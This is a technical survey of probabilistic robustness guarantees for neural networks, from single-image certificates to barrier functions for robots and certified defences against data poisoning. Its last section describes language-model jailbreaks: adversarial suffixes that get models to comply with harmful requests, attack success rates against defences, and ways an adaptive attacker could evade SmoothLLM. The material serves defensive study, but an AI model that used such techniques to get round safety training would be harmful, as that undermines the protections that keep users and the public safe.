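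### PROVEN: from linear bounds to a probability

A network's margin is the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. Many worst-case verifiers find a linear function that does not exceed this margin anywhere in the box of allowed inputs. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reuses that function to bound the probability of failure under random noise.

Suppose each brightness value can change by up to ε. Let m be the linear function's value at the original image, and let a₁, …, aₙ be its slopes. The worst case moves every brightness value in the harmful direction at once, so a certificate needs

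m > ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

Independent random changes mostly cancel out. If each one is symmetric around zero and stays within ±ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

failure probability ≤ exp(−m² / (2ε²(a₁² + … + aₙ²))).

To get the bound on the failure probability down to 1 in 10,000, m has to be 4.3ε times the square root of the sum of squared slopes. For a digit image with 784 brightness values and equal slopes, the worst-case condition requires m to be 28ε times the same square root, which is 6.5 times as large. As in Dvijotham and colleagues' work on latent variables, the linear function, which the verifier has already calculated, guarantees that all failures in the box lie on one side of a flat boundary.

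The gains in practice were much smaller than 6.5 times. The table gives the largest ε for three networks, averaged over ten images each.

| Network | No failures | Failure probability at most 0.01% | Failure probability at most 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.03158 | 0.05560 | 0.05818 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 |

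The last column shows that on the CIFAR-10 network, even tolerating failure 95% of the time hardly increases ε. The linear function has to stay below the margin throughout the box, so a larger box requires a looser function, and m soon drops to zero. A better verifier can fix this. For the two-layer digit network, the gain from accepting a 0.01% risk was 23% with an older bounding technique and 76% with a newer one.

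The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a confidence is a probability over the noise, computed without sampling. Each bound covers only one wrong class, so with ten classes one has to add nine failure probabilities.

Weng and colleagues' treatment of Gaussian noise has a more serious gap. Gaussian noise can leave any box, and nobody has proved anything about the linear function outside the box. Their three-standard-deviation rule keeps each brightness value inside the box 99.7% of the time, but with 784 independent values, about 88% of noisy images have at least one value outside. A valid bound has to add the probability that any value leaves the box, and keeping that probability below 0.01% requires a box that extends about 5.3 standard deviations in each direction.

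### Estimating failures too rare to count

For networks too large for such proofs, Webb and colleagues proposed a statistical method in 2018. It needs only the network's outputs, and Zhao identifies it as the first of its kind for probabilistic robustness. Let s be the highest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so that the network fails when s is zero or more. The method, adaptive multi-level splitting, reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events:

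1. Draw, say, 1,000 noisy copies of the image and calculate s for each.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest s, and take the lowest s among them as the first level.
3. Duplicate the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Move each one by small random steps, rejecting any step that drops below the level. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm chooses the steps so that the copies keep following the noise distribution above that level.
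4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that survived.

Six rounds at 10% give an estimate of one in a million. With 20 steps per copy, this takes about 100,000 runs of the network. The same number of plain random draws would include no failures 90% of the time. If the moved copies were fully independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that.

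The result is an estimate without the guaranteed confidence level of a Clopper-Pearson limit, because the moved copies are not independent. The copies also follow rising values of s, so they may never reach failures in a small pocket surrounded by inputs on which the network is confidently right. The estimate will then be too low, with no sign of the error. Zhao lists later versions that use gradients to search more efficiently, but these can also miss a pocket. All of these methods measure an average over noise around one image, so they don't cover an attacker who chooses the change to the image.

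### Local proofs at random inputs

An attacker usually controls the change to an input but not which clean input arrives. A guarantee can therefore cover the worst change to each input while averaging over clean inputs. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) gets such a guarantee by running a local robustness check on a random sample of inputs.

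For each sampled input they record two numbers: the network's confidence in its label, and the radius within which the local check finds no change of label. Then, for each confidence level κ, they take the smallest radius ρ among all sampled inputs with confidence κ or higher. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

Pr[radius < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ] < ε / p_min

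for all these pairs of κ and ρ at once. Here p_min is a lower limit on the share of inputs with confidence κ or higher. The theorem says nothing about confidence levels that are too rare in the sample to meet this limit.

The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the network, because each input is reduced to a point in a plane, with confidence on one axis and radius on the other. The counterexamples to any pair (ρ, κ) are the points in one corner of this plane. A sample is an ε-net if it has a point in every corner region that holds at least ε of the probability. Corner regions are simple shapes, so a random sample needs few points to become an ε-net.

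With ε = 0.0025, p_min = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the sample size is 31,635, and the theorem limits the share of insufficiently robust inputs to 5%. For a single pair chosen in advance, 1,840 draws without a counterexample would give the same ε at 99% confidence, so covering all pairs takes about 17 times as many. Measuring the share of non-robust inputs takes more samples than showing that it is small. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a sample size proportional to 1/ε². At 99% confidence, measuring the share to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 2.6 million draws, whereas 4,600 draws without a counterexample show that it is below 0.1%.

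Blohm and colleagues tested the method in 230 trials on 40 networks, comparing each result with 10,000 unseen test images. The images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials, including 78 of the 80 that used a real verifier. Those networks classified only handwritten digits, and trials on the larger ones, with 1.66 million parameters, took about four hours each.

The other 150 trials used projected gradient descent, with samples of 989,534 images, and 133 were consistent. The distances found by an attack are not certified radii, and the comparison with test images used the same attack, so it tests only whether those distances carry over to new images, not whether the images are robust. All the CIFAR-10 results have this limitation, including those for the largest network, which has 9.5 million parameters.

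The samples weren't true draws from the data distribution either, because Blohm and colleagues made them by adding Gaussian noise to a limited set of validation images. They prove that if the sampled and real distributions differ by a total variation distance of Λ, the bound becomes (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the settings above, Λ = 0.01 raises the limit from 5% to 31%, and by Λ = 0.024 the bound guarantees nothing. The distributions of noisy and real images probably differ by far more than that. The proof only needs the two distributions to be close after each image has been reduced to its two numbers. That is more plausible, but the theorem can't be applied without a limit on that distance.

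### Proxy certificates

A sample can show that most inputs are robust, but a user may also want to know whether to trust the prediction on a particular input. Randomised smoothing answers this question but needs thousands of runs per input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes a proxy certificate that needs only one. It adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold.

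To set the threshold, the developer collects n clean inputs without labels and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. Any input that the full certificate rejects but the proxy approves counts as a possible false approval. The developer then picks the lowest threshold for which

(1 + number of possible false approvals) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ),

where α is the false-approval rate to be guaranteed, r the distance an adversary can move an input and σ the noise level. For α = 5%, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.6%. The gap between 1.6% and 5% allows for the adversary. By the smoothing theorem, moving an input by r can raise a 1.6% chance of approval to 5% at most. The function that describes this increase is concave, so the limit also holds for the average over inputs.

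Whatever allowed change the adversary makes to a new input, the probability that the label has flipped and the proxy approves it anyway is guaranteed to be at most α. This probability is over the n calibration inputs, the new clean input and the noise. The adversary may know the network and the clean input but must choose the change before the system draws the noise.

On ImageNet at distance 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of images and the proxy certified 56.1%, with a measured false-approval rate of 2.3%. The proxy took 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those were used to choose the label. At distance 0.5, the proxy certified 29% of images, against 55% for full smoothing, and at 0.75 it certified none. If the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image, it also certifies the images that only full smoothing can certify, but at distance 0.14 it is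 only 2.4 times faster than full smoothing.

A false-approval rate of 5% may be fine for auditing a large dataset, but it is far too high for most safety claims. Lowering it takes a lot of data. For α = 1 in 100,000 at r = 0.25, the right-hand side of the formula is about 9 in 10 million, so the developer would need over a million calibration inputs, each with a full certificate.

The proof requires the calibration inputs and the new clean input to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. The new input is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 inputs, so its chance of a false approval matches the average over the whole set. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but images from the network's training set are not exchangeable with new ones, and summer photographs are not exchangeable with winter ones. The assumption also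 fails if an adversary can choose the clean photograph as well as the change to it.

Even when exchangeability holds, a low average error rate can hide a high error rate in one group. If a group makes up 5% of inputs, the proxy could wrongly approve every one of them and still meet α = 5%. The CIFAR-10 results at distance 0.12 show a milder imbalance. False approvals made up 2.8% of all images, but 6% of the images that the proxy approved. Among approved ships the figure was 3.8%, and among approved deer it was 12.4%. These counts include every approved image that the full certificate rejected, so some of those images may be robust. Setting a separate threshold for each class would fix the imbalance between classes, but not imbalances within a class, and it would require more calibration data.

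The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, and a developer has only one. With 500 calibration images at distance 0.12, the false-approval rate on clean images averaged 2.8% across randomly chosen sets, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

### Bounds from training data, and a floor under all of them

PAC-Bayes bounds ("probably approximately correct") need no fresh test data. The developer fixes a prior over network weights before seeing the training data, fits a posterior and draws a network from it. A draw fails on a training example if any allowed change to that example makes the network fail. If the posterior gives such failures zero probability on all n examples, then at confidence level 1 − δ

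average failure probability under attack ≤ (K + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the posterior average of log(posterior density / prior density). It measures how much the network learned from the data. The left-hand side is the joint failure probability over the allowed changes to a clean input, averaged over clean inputs. It therefore covers an attacker who can inspect the drawn network. Counting the training failures requires certificates rather than attacks.

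With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the logarithm adds only about 0.02 percentage points to the bound. The bound can't go below that, even when K = 0 and the network has learned nothing. But K can easily be in the thousands for a large network, and K = 5,000 adds 10 percentage points.

Some errors are unavoidable when an input could belong to more than one class. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach is called the Bayes error, and an adversary raises it. For example, two equally common classes might differ in one measurement that follows a bell curve in each class, with standard deviation 1 and averages 4 apart. The best classifier is then wrong 2.3% of the time. If an adversary can shift the measurement by 1 towards the other class, the averages are in effect only 2 apart, and no classifier can get below 15.9%, however it was trained or certified.

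### Carrying a test result into deployment

All these averages refer to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing, Q(x) its probability in deployment and p(x) the system's failure probability on x. Suppose no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in testing, so Q(x) ≤ k·P(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by p(x) and adding up over all inputs gives

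failure probability in deployment = Σ Q(x)p(x) ≤ k·Σ P(x)p(x) = k × failure probability in testing.

For continuous inputs, densities and integrals replace probabilities and sums. With k = 1,000, a system that fails on 1 in 100,000 test inputs can fail on up to 1 in 100 inputs in deployment, which happens if every failing input becomes 1,000 times as common. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 in deployment, the developer has to show a rate of at most 1 in 100 million in testing, which takes about 460 million draws without a failure at 99% confidence.

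Blohm and colleagues add the total variation distance between the two distributions to the failure probability. If that distance is 1%, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 in testing becomes a bound of just over 1%. The ratio condition multiplies the failure probability instead, which preserves a small probability better, but it requires a limit on k at every input, including inputs too rare to appear in any sample.

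For high-dimensional inputs, k can be enormous even when the two distributions look alike. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph has Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, and the deployed camera makes every brightness value one level out of 255 higher. Nobody would notice, but the total shift is 2.2σ in Euclidean distance. The density ratio has no upper limit, so the simple rule gives no bound. The smoothing theorem still applies, and it shows that a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 rises to at most 1.8%.

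A developer can sometimes limit k by design. For example, if inputs fall into 1,000 known categories and the tests draw equally from each, k is at most 1,000 for any mix of categories in deployment. This requires the inputs within each category to follow the same distribution as in the tests. The bound still holds if users suddenly favor different categories, or if an adversary can choose the category but not the input within it. But an adversary who can write the input can pick one that the tests would almost never have drawn, and then no useful k exists.

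## 2020 to 2026: systems that act over many steps

The bounds described so far cover one decision on one input. A delivery robot makes a decision every second, and each one changes what its camera captures next. A guarantee for the robot has to cover a whole run of H steps, where H is the horizon, because a single failure may hurt someone.

### From one step to a whole run

Suppose that after every possible failure-free history, the probability of failing at the next step is at most δ. Then

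Pr[at least one failure in H steps] ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^H.

The proof uses the chain rule of probability to write the probability of getting through all H steps without failure as a product of H factors. Each factor is the probability of getting through one step given that no earlier step failed, which is an average over the failure-free histories up to that point. After every such history, the chance of getting through the next step is at least 1 − δ, so the average is too. The product is therefore at least (1 − δ)^H.

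The bound holds even when the steps are dependent. An adversary may watch the run and adapt, as long as every input is allowed and the adversary chooses it before the system draws its randomness for that step. A per-input bound is therefore enough if the system draws fresh randomness at every step.

When Hδ is small, the bound is close to Hδ. Keeping the failure probability of a 10,000-step run below 1% requires a δ of about one in a million. The same calculation applies to run-time gates, which check each action of a tool-using agent.

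A bound on the average failure probability can't be combined across steps this way. Suppose a warehouse floor has 1,000 squares, and the robot always fails on one of them, at the top of a stairwell, and on no other. Its failure probability averaged over the squares is 0.001, so the formula would give about 1% over ten steps. But if its route always reaches the stairwell at step ten, it fails on every run.

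The average would have to cover the squares the robot actually occupies at each step. If that average is at most δ at every step, adding up the H steps gives a failure probability of at most Hδ. Measuring the average requires testing whole runs with the final controller, because changing the controller also changes the route.

### Repeated attempts

The same formula applies to an adversary who keeps trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 10,000 attempts and 99% over about 46,000. Limiting each account to ten attempts reduces the chance to 0.1% per account, but an adversary with 1,000 accounts can still make 10,000 attempts and has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

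Attempts are independent only if the system draws new randomness each time. If a developer draws a network's weights once and keeps them, a joint bound of 1 in 10,000 on that draw covers any number of attempts with allowed inputs.

### An adversary who changes the odds

A Markov chain is a set of states with a table of probabilities for moving between them, where the next state depends only on the current one. In *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021) study an adversary who can change each entry in the table by up to ε, as long as every row still adds up to 1. In a warehouse, the adversary could do this by sending a second robot to block an aisle more often.

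When failures are rare, a small absolute shift in the transition probabilities can greatly increase the chance of failure. The simplest chain has two states, working and failed. If the system fails with probability 0.001 per step, it fails within 100 steps with probability 9.5%. An adversary who can shift each transition probability by up to ε = 0.001 can raise the chance per step to 0.002 and the total to 18%. With ε = 0.01, the total reaches 67%.

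The chance of failure also depends on whether the adversary can add new transitions. If the chance is originally zero, an adversary who can only alter existing transitions can't make this system fail, but one who can add transitions can raise the chance to 9.5% with ε = 0.001. Oakley and colleagues define threat models of both types, and in each type the adversary controls either chosen states or chosen transitions.

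With more states, the best attack may push the system towards a state from which failure becomes likely several steps later. The probability of success is linear in the adversary's changes after one step, quadratic after two, and generally non-convex over longer runs. *Adversarial Robustness of AI Agents Acting in Probabilistic Environments*, an earlier paper by Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis, described a tool that handled two steps. In 2021 they used a numerical search that repeatedly adjusts the table and recalculates the exact success probability. With 225 states and 20 alterable transitions, the search took just under five minutes.

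On a five-by-five grid, an agent had a probability above 95% of reaching its goal within 200 steps when there was no adversary. An adversary with ε = 0.3 who controlled five squares and could add transitions cut this probability to nearly zero. An adversary who controlled three squares and could only alter existing transitions cut it to 85%. The 85% isn't a guaranteed minimum, because the search may have missed a stronger attack.

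Oakley and colleagues show that certifying robustness reduces to a known problem about interval Markov chains, in which every transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. Working backwards gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of failing within k steps from state s, so that V_0 is 1 for failed states and 0 for the rest. To find V_k(s), the method first gives every transition out of s its lower limit. It then assigns the leftover probability to the successors of s in decreasing order of V_{k−1}, filling each up to its upper limit until nothing is left. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) describes this shortcut, which avoids a general-purpose optimiser.

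The calculation lets the adversary choose a new table at every step. It therefore also covers Oakley and colleagues' adversary, who must choose one table at the start, though the bound may then be higher than necessary.

### Barrier functions

A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so no finite table describes them exactly. The rule for composing steps still applies, but its bound can be too loose to be useful because δ must hold for every state. If a drone a millimetre from a wall has a 50% chance of hitting it at the next step, δ must be at least 0.5, even if the drone almost never gets that close.

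A stochastic barrier function B avoids this problem by giving each state a danger score. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, state the conditions:

- B is never negative, and it is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- B is at most η at every state where a run can start.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is at most its current value plus β.

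The probability of leaving the safe set within N steps is then at most η + Nβ. If we freeze each run when it becomes unsafe, the expected score starts at no more than η and rises by at most β per step, so it is at most η + Nβ after N steps. Every failed run has a score of at least 1, and no run has a negative score, so the probability of failure can't exceed the expected score.

Suppose a controller halves a drone's sideways offset x at every step, and wind adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The drone starts within 0.1 metres of its path and is safe while it stays within 1 metre. With the score B(x) = x², the starting score is at most η = 0.01. The expected score after a step is 0.25x² + 0.01, which exceeds x² by at most β = 0.01. Over ten steps, the failure probability is at most 0.01 + 10 × 0.01 = 11%.

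With B(x) = x⁴, the same calculation gives η = 0.0001, β = 0.00036 and a bound of 0.37%. The true probability is below 10^−15. Both bounds are correct but far too high. Much of the work is therefore finding a good B.

The bound covers an adversary only if the third condition holds for every disturbance the adversary is allowed to cause. If the adversary can push the drone by up to 0.05 metres at each step, after seeing its position but before the wind is known, β for the squared score rises from 0.01 to 0.0133. The bound over ten steps then rises from 11% to 14%.

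When β = 0, the expected score never increases, and the failure probability is at most η over any horizon. A system with added Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set cannot have β = 0 unless η is at least 1. At every step, the noise has at least some fixed chance of pushing the system out of the safe set, so the failure probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Laurenti and Lahijanian point out that such a system has zero probability of staying safe over an infinite horizon. A useful guarantee for it therefore has to state a finite horizon.

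### Barriers compared with grids

The other common approach divides the safe set into cells and treats each cell as a state of an interval Markov chain. The chain bounds each transition probability by its lowest and highest values over the points in the cell. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that grids and barriers approximate the same backward calculation of the failure probability. A grid keeps a separate worst-case value for each cell and step. A barrier instead uses one number for all steps, β, which is the largest expected rise anywhere in the safe set, and adds it at every step even if the system is rarely near where that rise occurs.

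The methods were compared on a point that moves along a line in Gaussian steps with standard deviation 0.1. The point starts within 0.25 of the centre and has to stay within 1 of the centre for ten steps. The table converts the reported safety probabilities into failure probabilities.

| Method | Proved upper limit on failure |
|---|---|
| Barrier: 0 when safe, 1 when unsafe | 100% |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 2 | 99.9% |
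| Barrier: polynomial of degree 4 | 17.3% |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 16 | 16.1% |
| Barrier: small neural network | 19.8% |
| Grid: cells 0.1 wide | 24.9% |
| Grid: cells 0.02 wide | 2.5% |
| True failure probability | 1.2% |

The barrier in the top row reproduces the simple per-step rule, because its β is the highest chance of failing at the next step from any safe state. That chance is about one half at the edge of the safe set, so the bound is vacuous over ten steps. Polynomial barriers give much tighter bounds, but raising the degree from 12 to 16 brought no improvement, and the best bound is still about 14 times the true value. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that a grid's bound approaches the true value as the cells shrink, a guarantee that barriers of this kind generally lack.

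The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The finer grid uses 100 cells for one dimension, and the same resolution in six dimensions would take a trillion. Barriers don't always need a grid, but the number of terms in a polynomial barrier also grows quickly with dimension, and so does the work of proving that a neural network barrier meets the three conditions.

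Mazouz and colleagues' software shows roughly what is practical in 2026. It can search for two families of barriers. In the first, B is a polynomial that is a sum of squares, which guarantees that it is never negative and turns the search into a standard convex problem. In the second, B is constant within each cell, and linear programming can find the values. In tests on more than 30 cases with one to six dimensions, the software handled systems with twice as many dimensions as its closest competitor could. Six is still far fewer than the thousands of brightness values in a camera image, so these methods suit a low-dimensional description of a robot's motion much better than its raw camera input.

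### MOSAIC: proofs for learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error which action to take. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built MOSAIC to bound the failure probability of a controller trained this way. MOSAIC assumes that the equations of motion are known and deterministic, and that the randomness comes from hardware faults. In their experiments, the hardware executed each command twice with probability 0.2.

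From one exact starting position, seven steps with two possible outcomes each give at most 128 sequences, and a computer can simply list them. Covering every starting position in a region is harder, because there are infinitely many. MOSAIC uses boxes:

1. Enclose a range of positions and speeds in a box.
2. Split the box until the network provably chooses the same action throughout each piece.
3. Use interval arithmetic to find where each piece can go after a normal command and after a doubled one, and enclose each result in a new box.
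4. Repeat for every step, and count a box as failed if any point in it is a failure.
5. Work backwards to the start, always assuming that the true position lies in the piece with the highest failure probability.

The result is an upper bound on the failure probability for every start in the box. Splitting the starting boxes further can lower it.

Bacci and Parker tested networks with three layers of 64 units on two standard balancing tasks: a pendulum, described by its angle and speed, and a pole on a moving cart, described by four variables. For the pendulum, they proved a failure probability of zero for part of the starting region. That calculation used up to about 225,000 boxes and took roughly 50 minutes. The calculation for the cart used 75,000 boxes and took 30 minutes.

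Both proofs cover only seven steps, while training runs could last 1,000. A seven-step bound of 1 in 10,000 would give a bound of about 1.4% over 1,000 steps, but only if it held from every state the system could be in at the end of each seven-step block. The fault model also doesn't cover an adversary who alters the sensor readings. To cover one, step 2 would have to allow every action the network might choose on any altered reading.

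### Bayesian networks that predict step after step

MOSAIC needs the equations of motion. In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (2024), Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues instead train a Bayesian neural network on data to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then bound the probability of reaching a goal within N steps without entering an unsafe region.

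The method divides the states into cells and works backwards from the goal, which has a value of 1. Each step combines lower bounds on the probabilities of moving between cells with the values already calculated. The same recursion can choose the action with the highest guaranteed probability in each cell. On the hardest task, choosing actions this way gave more than four times as many certifiable states as purely data-driven controllers, and more than three times the average guaranteed probability.

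Those ratios don't give the absolute level of safety, since tripling a guarantee of 10% gives only 30%. They also compare proved lower bounds, so some of the gain may come from controllers that are easier to verify rather than safer. Wicker and colleagues say the method doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement learning environments.

The model also draws new weights at every step of a run, as is common in this field. If the real system follows one fixed but unknown function, redrawing the weights can make the bound too high or too low. Suppose 10% of the functions in the posterior make a vehicle drift left at every step, the others cause no drift, and the vehicle crashes after ten consecutive steps of drift. The crash probability is 10% if one function applies for the whole run, but 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion, if a new function is drawn at each step.

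Suppose instead that 1% of the functions cause an immediate crash and the others are always safe. Over 100 steps, the probability of a crash is 1% if one function is drawn and kept, but 63% if a new function is drawn at every step. P_safe avoids this problem because it concerns a single draw of the weights, but it doesn't cover states outside its set of allowed inputs. Like P_safe, the closed-loop bounds hold only for the posterior used to calculate them.

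### When the model of the environment is wrong

All these proofs require a model that contains the real behaviour of the environment. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) distinguishes two ways of handling unknown parameters. If only the set of possible values is known, one can prove safety for the worst value in it. If the values have a probability distribution, one can sample them and prove that the system is safe for most values. A parameter that an adversary controls requires the worst-case guarantee.

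If the transition probabilities are estimated from data, the guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level. For a system with one working state, 1,000 independent trials of a single step without a failure give an upper bound of 0.46% on the probability of failure per step, at 99% confidence. The probability of failure over 100 steps could then still be as high as 37%. If a table has 100 estimated transition probabilities, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.99% to give 99% confidence in the whole table.

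*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) points out that the standard barrier bound holds only if the unsafe region stays still, so it doesn't cover a robot among moving vehicles unless the model also describes how the vehicles move. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) finds that some earlier barrier conditions require a bounded function, which rules out ordinary polynomials when the safe set is unbounded.

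Disturbances can also fall outside the assumed set. If this happens with probability at most q at each step, it can raise the failure probability over N steps by at most Nq. With q = 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, the increase could be as much as 10%, even if the proof for disturbances inside the set is perfect. Engineers may be able to estimate q for wind from weather records, but for an adversary it depends on whether the limits on their access hold.

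### Altered training data as a disturbance

Training a network is also a process with many steps. The state is the list of parameters, and each step updates them using a random batch of data. Taheri and Zamani (2026) use this view in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* to bound the effect of poisoning, in which an adversary alters the training data. They look for a barrier showing that the final parameters stay in a safe set with high probability, even under the worst changes to the data within a given ℓ_p distance, and then search for the largest distance they can certify.

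*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) takes a worst-case approach to the same problem. It bounds the parameters that training could reach if an adversary altered a limited number of examples in any way. A barrier can instead account for the randomness in training, which avoids the need to assume the worst batch at every step. Both approaches certify a single training procedure, unlike Rose and Oprea's method, which takes a vote over thousands of models.

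Even a small network has thousands of parameters, far more than the six dimensions in Mazouz and colleagues' tests. Taheri and Zamani therefore represent the barrier with a neural network and use sampled scenarios to show, at a stated confidence level, that it meets the required conditions. They report experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

An adversary may be able to steer training towards unsampled parameters where the barrier's conditions fail. Ruling this out requires a further argument, such as a limit on how quickly the quantities in those conditions can change between samples. The safe set must also contain only parameters that give an accurate model. Even then, the certificate covers only changes to the training data, so an adversary who alters the input after deployment requires a separate certificate.

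## 2023 to 2025: language models and bounds that hold for every prompt

A small enough change to an image doesn't change its correct label, but no measure of distance between texts has this property. Inserting "not" into an instruction reverses it, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. Prompts also have far too many variations to check one at a time. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^94 ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

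Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Zou and others showed in 2023 that an automatic search can find a string of tokens that makes a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The same string often works on other requests and other models.

Some later certificates cover limited changes to a harmful prompt. Others cover every possible prompt but only limit the probability of forbidden output.

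### Erasing what the adversary added

In 2023 Aounon Kumar and others proposed erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. To protect against up to d tokens added at the end, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then repeatedly erases the last token and runs the filter again until d tokens are gone. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

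If an adversary adds at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the erased versions is the original request, so erase-and-check catches the altered prompt whenever the filter catches the original. This proves that the certified detection rate is at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful requests, which one can estimate by counting how many the filter catches in a sample.

Covering 20 added tokens takes 21 runs of the filter. If the adversary can insert tokens anywhere in the prompt, the number of versions grows quickly. A 100-token prompt with up to three insertions has 166,751 versions to check. Each version also gives the filter another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags each version with probability 1%, checking 21 versions could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 21%.

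The guarantee doesn't cover a reworded request, or one that the filter misses even in its plain form.

### SmoothLLM and the fragility of attacks

SmoothLLM (Robey et al., 2023) adapts randomised smoothing to prompts. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the language model on every copy. It then takes a majority vote across the answers on whether the attack has worked, and returns one of the answers that agree with the vote.

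The defence relies on attacks being brittle, and its original certificate assumes that changing c or more characters of the adversary's string always makes the attack fail. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two seven-billion-parameter models, using 500 harmful requests and two known attacks. The success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it didn't drop to zero.

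They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once c or more characters of its string have changed. Let α be the probability that the attack fails on one noisy copy. Then

α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[at least c of the changed characters fall in the adversary's string],

and the binomial distribution gives the probability that the vote goes the right way.

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, the adversary wrote 100 of them, and SmoothLLM changes 24 in each copy. A curve fitted to the results for Llama 2 puts the attack's success rate at 0.292·exp(−0.376c) + 0.013, where c is the number of changes in the adversary's string. This rate is below 5% when c is at least 6, which happens 97.8% of the time. The chance α that a single copy stops the attack is therefore at least 0.929. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the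 attack, but their formula gives 99.998% for ten copies and 98.6% for three.

These figures are too optimistic, because the 5% is an average over attacks and the formula needs a limit that holds for each attack. Suppose 5% of the adversary's strings survive any change and the other 95% fail after any change. The average success rate is then 5%, but the vote stops only 95% of attacks, however many copies it uses. Strings that survive any change may be why the fitted curve never falls below 0.013, however many characters are changed.

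An adversary who knows about SmoothLLM would look for strings that still work after some characters change, or phrase the request in persuasive ordinary language, which people and models can read despite typos. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that the second attack they tested, which rewords the request, needs more changed characters than the first for the same ε. They also warn that the fitted curve may not hold for other attacks or models. Their bound therefore applies to attacks that behave like the tested ones, not to every string an adversary could add.

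### Attacks from above, proofs from below

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave upper and lower bounds on robustness. For the upper bound, they attacked several defences on 50 harmful requests, adding 20 tokens to each. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a fixed list.

When the adversary had full access to the defended system, the refusal rates of four deterministic defences fell to 0% in 11 of 12 combinations of defence and model, and to 2% in the other. When the adversary couldn't see the defence, one of the four had refused every request on Llama-3-8B under all six attacks tested.

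Models with defences that randomly alter the prompt still refused 62% to 88% of requests when attackers had full access. Chen and colleagues think the true robustness of these defences is much lower, because randomness can make a failure harder to find without removing it. Twenty added tokens can also change what a request means. For example, adding an instruction to refuse and explain the danger can make a harmful request harmless.

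For the lower bound, they certify a safety detector that reads noisy copies of the prompt. One type of noise masks each token with probability m. Let p be the probability that the detector flags a noisy copy of the original harmful prompt, and suppose the adversary replaces d tokens. With probability m^d, the mask hides all d positions, and the two prompts then give identical noisy copies. In the worst case, the detector flags every copy of the original in which at least one of those positions is visible, and no such copy of the altered prompt. Therefore

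probability of flagging the altered prompt ≥ p − (1 − m^d).

With m = 0.1 and d = 2, this is 0.01 if the detector flags every noisy copy of the original, and zero if it flags 99% of them. To get any certificates, Chen and colleagues treat a prompt as harmful when the detector flags a noisy copy with probability at least 4.6 in 100,000. The table shows the average number of replaced tokens they could certify per prompt, using a million noisy copies and 99% confidence.

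| Model used as detector | Noise masks tokens | Noise swaps in random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens must change before a request stops being harmful, and the average was about three. A detector that still flags the request once it is harmless is making a mistake, so much larger bounds would be suspicious on requests this short.

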